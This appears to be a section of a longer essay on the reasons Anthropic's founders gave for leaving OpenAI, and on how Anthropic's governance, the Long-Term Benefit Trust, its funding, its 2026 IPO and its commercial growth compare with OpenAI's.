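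In June he gave his bluntest public answer, to Emily Chang in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that Anthropic faces difficult decisions every day and does not know whether it is making the right ones. People could validly disagree about safety in many ways, he said, and his group had disagreed with OpenAI about some of it, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave." People at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was different when you could not trust someone, when their values were not what they claimed, and when you saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty." He saw no point in arguing with people you did not trust and whose vision you did not share.

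Many more people probably saw a shortened version of his answer. Bloomberg's three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), omits his opening remark about the hard decisions Anthropic faces and ends before he says that Anthropic is offering an example of how to deploy AI responsibly. These cuts and the title make the answer sound as if distrust was the real reason and safety a pretext, although the clip includes his statement that they had disagreed about safety. Business Today focused its story on his line about not trusting people, but still attributed the departure to concerns over safety and governance.

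His sister, Daniela Amodei, gave a much milder account that year in a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) posted on 29 June. "We were running towards something versus running away from something," she said. The founders wanted an organization with safety and responsibility at the forefront, and they had expected it to be "a commercial entity" because AI would create so much economic value. She did not criticize Altman. As Anthropic's president, she had the same commercial interest as her brother, so rivalry alone does not explain how harshly he spoke.

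The table compares what each speaker said about safety, leaders and commerce.

| Date | Speaker | Safety as a reason | OpenAI's leaders | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Dario Amodei, in the memo | Yes | No reported criticism of their honesty | A quarter of the ideal mix |
| March 2022 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Yes | No criticism | Not given as a reason |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei | Yes | No criticism, but stressed trust among the founders | Not given as a reason |
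| November 2024 | Dario Amodei | Yes | Hinted at dishonesty | Denied opposing it |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Yes | Not serious enough about safety | Not given as a reason |
| July 2025 | Benjamin Mann | Yes, the main one | Balanced safety against other interests | Had helped with the Microsoft deal |
| July 2025 | Dario Amodei | Yes, through decisions on releases | Insincere and dishonest | Not given as a reason |
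| June 2026 | Dario Amodei | Yes, but not enough alone | Dishonest | A business model should fit a company's values |
| 2026 | Daniela Amodei | Yes | No criticism | Expected from the start |

Safety appears in every row of the table, so trust did not replace it as a reason. Fortune (2026) still reported in February that Dario Amodei had left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on leaving Sam Altman’s OpenAI to start Anthropic* reports that he also gave the investor Nikhil Kamath the same explanation he had given in 2023, that he left because of two convictions, one about scaling and one about safety.

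The trust explanation also predates June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* summarized the Kantrowitz interview as describing "a fundamental loss of trust in the leadership's sincerity." Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported the same remarks in August 2025 and noted that Amodei had not mentioned Altman directly.

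Amodei did change his emphasis. In 2023 he mostly praised the people he had left with, but by 2025 he was condemning the people he had left behind. One possible reason is that attacking Altman's honesty became more useful to Anthropic as the companies fought for the same customers and investors. Another is that the charge became easier to make after November 2023, when OpenAI's own directors fired Altman partly because they did not trust what he told them. By most accounts Amodei had been complaining about Altman's promises since 2018, so the grievance was not new, but he chose to make it public when it could do a competitor the most harm.

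In his latest version, he also says more about why he left than he did in the earlier ones. If disagreements over safety were "not sufficient," he might have stayed at OpenAI despite the same commercial risks if he had believed its leaders. Mann's explanation does not imply this, because honest leaders can also rank safety below something else. The reluctant founder's does not either, since that person had wanted to work at a nonprofit all along.

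## Anthropic's own path to commercial products

Anthropic's founders could choose their new company's legal form, investors and leaders, so their choices are evidence of what they had objected to at OpenAI. The company they set up in early 2021 could, like OpenAI, take investors' money and sell AI. It differed mainly in who controlled it.

### Legal form and first investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI adopted in 2025. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the company's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity," and its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. The group had considered a nonprofit, which at least one founder argued for.

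In May 2021, Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn and Moskovitz had ties to effective altruism and were more likely than most investors to accept slow returns in exchange for safety work. None of the investors Anthropic named was a cloud company that wanted models for its own products, as Microsoft was when it invested in OpenAI in 2019.

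Dario Amodei said in the announcement that Anthropic would make research advances and then deploy its systems "in a way that benefits people," though it would "concentrate on research in the immediate term." He did not promise that the company would stay out of the market. In 2025 he told Kahn that the founders had started with no idea how or when they would make money.

Anthropic's founders knew they would need a lot of money. At the estimated cost of training GPT-3, the $124 million from their first funding round would have paid for about 27 training runs. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, Perrigo reported Amodei's estimate that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. At that cost, the first round would have paid for four runs at most, and possibly less than half of one. Amodei expected leading models to cost about $1 billion in 2024. To study the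 largest models, Anthropic would need either very large donations or revenue from customers.

Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced its second round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He invested $500 million through FTX and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The founders, who had left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its leaders, took their largest early investment from a man who was deceiving his customers. This is a reason not to treat them as expert judges of character, though it has no bearing on whether Altman was honest.

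### The trust that elects directors

The law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors good reason to please stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust that holds a special class of stock, which elects some of the directors but earns nothing. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

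Anthropic's board chose the Trust's first five trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. The first group included Paul Christiano, the former head of OpenAI's alignment team, who had not wanted to join Anthropic. An earlier version of the Trust appears in the 2021 investment documents, but it would not have elected a director until 2023.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number of directors the Trust elects rises over time. In mid-2024 the Trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to choose three by that November. The trustees were slow to use this power. In 2025 they had chosen only two of the five, and Anthropic did not announce that their choices made up a majority until Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board.

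By October 2026 the Trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive breaks ties, so if the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter.

The founders increased their control when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company owned by seven of them received one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. They keep those votes even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Public buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter," according to the prospectus, quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

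In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Its four members that October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Christiano was no longer a member.

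### Compared with OpenAI LP

| | OpenAI LP, 2019 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary duty | The Charter, even at investors' expense | A balance between stockholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| Who controls the board | The nonprofit, whose own directors ran the company | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
| Financial stakes of those in control | A minority of directors could have one | Trustees have none, but the founders hold about 240 million shares each |
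| Limit on investors' returns | 100 times for the first round, 20 times for Microsoft | None |
| Share set aside for the public | Everything above the caps | About 5% of the company, plus founders' pledges |
| Power of large corporate investors | Microsoft could veto a merger or a change of structure | Amazon and Google hold shares without votes, except where the law requires them |
| Changing the safeguards | OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure | The Trust can agree to changes, or a large enough majority of stockholders can impose them |

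Anthropic's terms were in several ways more favorable to investors than OpenAI's had been. Unlike OpenAI, it never capped investors' returns, and it did not tell them that the mission would always come first. If the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they disliked investors getting rich, they would probably have kept the cap or lowered it.

Anthropic limited investors' power more strictly, which matches a complaint Amodei reportedly made in 2019. He had wanted Microsoft to have no way to block an acquisition, and at Anthropic the large technology investors have almost no votes. Amazon and Google may have had their own reasons to accept this, such as avoiding trouble with competition regulators. The founders' 50.1% also fits the view that the departures came from a rivalry over power, since people who had wanted more control at OpenAI now had a lot of it at Anthropic.

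The money set aside for the public is harder to compare, because most of Anthropic's is only pledged, while OpenAI's charity already owns its shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at its public offering price. Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would add roughly $110 billion at the same price. The total would be close to the roughly $200 billion OpenAI's charity holds.

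### From a withheld chatbot to $17 billion a quarter

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its AI assistant, in the spring of 2022. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. NDTV reported that Amodei later said he had feared starting "an arms race." OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Perrigo thought the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that holding Claude back was probably the right decision but "not totally clear-cut."

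This decision is the best evidence that Anthropic would give up money for caution. Still, it resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, because Anthropic had no paying customers waiting and nobody yet knew how popular a chatbot could be. The sacrifice would have seemed much smaller to a 50-person laboratory in the summer of 2022 than it does in hindsight.

ChatGPT removed most of Anthropic's reason to hold Claude back. In March 2023 the company said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and what was publicly available had narrowed. A month later TechCrunch described Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months.

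The pitch surprised people who had understood that Anthropic would not push the limits of what AI could do. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the company's statement, one commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the AI race but not lead it, to avoid speeding it up. The commenter thought Claude was ahead of other public models when it came out. Any such policy had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable system available to the public.

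The large cloud companies paid for much of this growth. Amazon committed $8 billion and made Claude available to its cloud customers, and Google also invested. Like Microsoft in 2019, they were buying a stake and a way to sell more computing. Anthropic also sold Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it avoided tying itself to one company as OpenAI had. It still faced the pressure that comes with needing more money. In a memo to employees that leaked in 2025, Amodei acknowledged that investors from the Gulf states could gain "soft power" through the implicit promise of future funding. He proposed accepting only money that came without conditions.

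Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. With costs this large, Anthropic cannot easily hold its best model back from sale for months, as it chose to do in 2022.

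On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering.

### Can anyone measure 75% public good?

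In his farewell memo at OpenAI, Amodei described the ideal company as 75% public good and 25% market. Staffing would be a better test of that ratio than revenue, because a laboratory could earn all its revenue from customers and still spend most of it on safety research. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, and Kahn wrote that it was hiring "an army of salespeople" along with researchers.

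But much of the research serves both the public good and commerce. Anthropic sorts its projects into capabilities, which make models better at any task; alignment capabilities, which make them more helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which tests whether alignment methods work. A laboratory that spent 40% of its research budget on the first, 35% on the second and 25% on the third would have a public-good share of 60% if the second category counted and 25% if it did not. Anthropic says that research on alignment capabilities is often economically valuable, and the success of InstructGPT supports that.

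Other figures are easy to find, but they don't show how often Anthropic chose safety when doing so cost it money. The Trust is entitled to 57% of the board seats, and the Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the stock. A charge for matching employees' donations made up about 11% of operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, suggested a better approach in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She said the real test comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly." Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 passes that test, with the reservations above. The prospectus gives less reason for confidence. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow its development of AI unless the whole industry did.

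The 75/25 proposal is therefore too vague for anyone to prove that Anthropic abandoned it. But a colleague who read the memo in 2020 and expected a research laboratory with a small product business would have been badly wrong about the Anthropic of 2026.

### The charge that the founders sped up the race

Some critics who share the founders' fears are harsher. They argue that the founders accelerated AI at OpenAI and then again by starting a competitor.

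Much of the evidence comes from Hao's history of OpenAI. By her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him over colleagues who preferred smaller steps. His group also published its work on scaling, so other laboratories learned what to try.

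Hao reports that rivals responded after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. The head of Google's AI research urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. DeepMind moved more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta asked their managers to do the same. The critics reject the defence that someone else would soon have built such models anyway, because executives at Google and Meta refused to spend heavily until they saw ChatGPT.

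Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a hurry because training costs were rising so quickly that they had limited time to start a competitor. One of them told Hao, "we're on a clock." Hao concludes that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI only in style, with the same pursuit of scale and the same secrecy.

The first part of this argument is strong. Anthropic's own *Core views on AI safety* credits its founding team with the scaling laws and GPT-3. The evidence about rivals is more mixed. If executives waited for ChatGPT, then ChatGPT did most to start the race. OpenAI released it almost two years after the founders had left, while Anthropic was holding back Claude. The founders had helped make ChatGPT possible, but so had Sutskever and others who stayed at OpenAI and wanted to build larger models anyway. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably have moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

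Hao's verdict on Anthropic describes its spending and models more accurately than its governance. Anthropic did give Amazon and Google different terms from those OpenAI gave Microsoft, but the difference would matter only in a dispute, and an investor can apply pressure without a vote.

### The founders' reply

Anthropic's main answer is the one the Amodeis gave in 2022, that safety research has to be done on the largest models. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company added that some safety methods only work with a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers train a model using a written set of principles, and the model has to be good enough to judge whether an answer follows them. The company also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need to have worked with them to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

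Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. But staying far behind would slow research the company considered vital.

Christiano has defended the scaling at OpenAI on different grounds. Some people there worried that if laboratories built AI slowly while computers kept improving, a later group could suddenly use far more hardware and advance too fast for anyone to adapt. In hindsight, he thought this concern was real and probably outweighed the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. Critics reply that AI companies' demand led chipmakers to produce more hardware, so building early did not simply use up a fixed supply.

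The founders also argue that a careful competitor can raise standards for everyone, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money." A Salesforce executive gave some support for this, telling Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure.

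A bet that safety will be profitable is little help when safety loses money. The 2023 pledge was voluntary, and Anthropic later amended a core principle of its safety policy as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety," according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Her criticism is too dismissive, since rivals imitated the policy. But the argument for staying at the frontier has no obvious stopping point, because it justifies each larger model, and the sales needed to pay for it, as well as it justified the last.

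### Later sales and earlier distrust

Anthropic's growth is evidence against the idea that its founders left OpenAI because they opposed selling AI. They planned from the start to deploy their models, did not cap investors' returns, and had a product on the market within about two years. The clearest exception is a reluctant founder who wanted a nonprofit but joined anyway.

The founders' distrust of OpenAI's leaders does not appear to have been a pretext. Hao reports that before leaving, Dario Amodei and others complained to individual board members about how Altman made decisions. They said he had treated the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 as settled while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. A person who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted both Altman and Brockman. These are later recollections from unnamed people, but they describe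 complaints made before Anthropic had anything to sell. Perrigo also published his account in 2024, when Amodei was still avoiding the subject in public.

Anthropic's revenue also does not show that the distrust of Altman was mistaken. Whether he misled his colleagues depends on what he told them in 2019 and 2020, not on whether those who left later built a commercial business of their own.

Anthropic's experience makes Amodei's suspicions about how Microsoft got its veto less certain. He has since had to raise far larger sums, and has acknowledged that such money can come with influence. Some of what looked like bad faith in 2019 may have been what OpenAI had to concede to get Microsoft's $1 billion.
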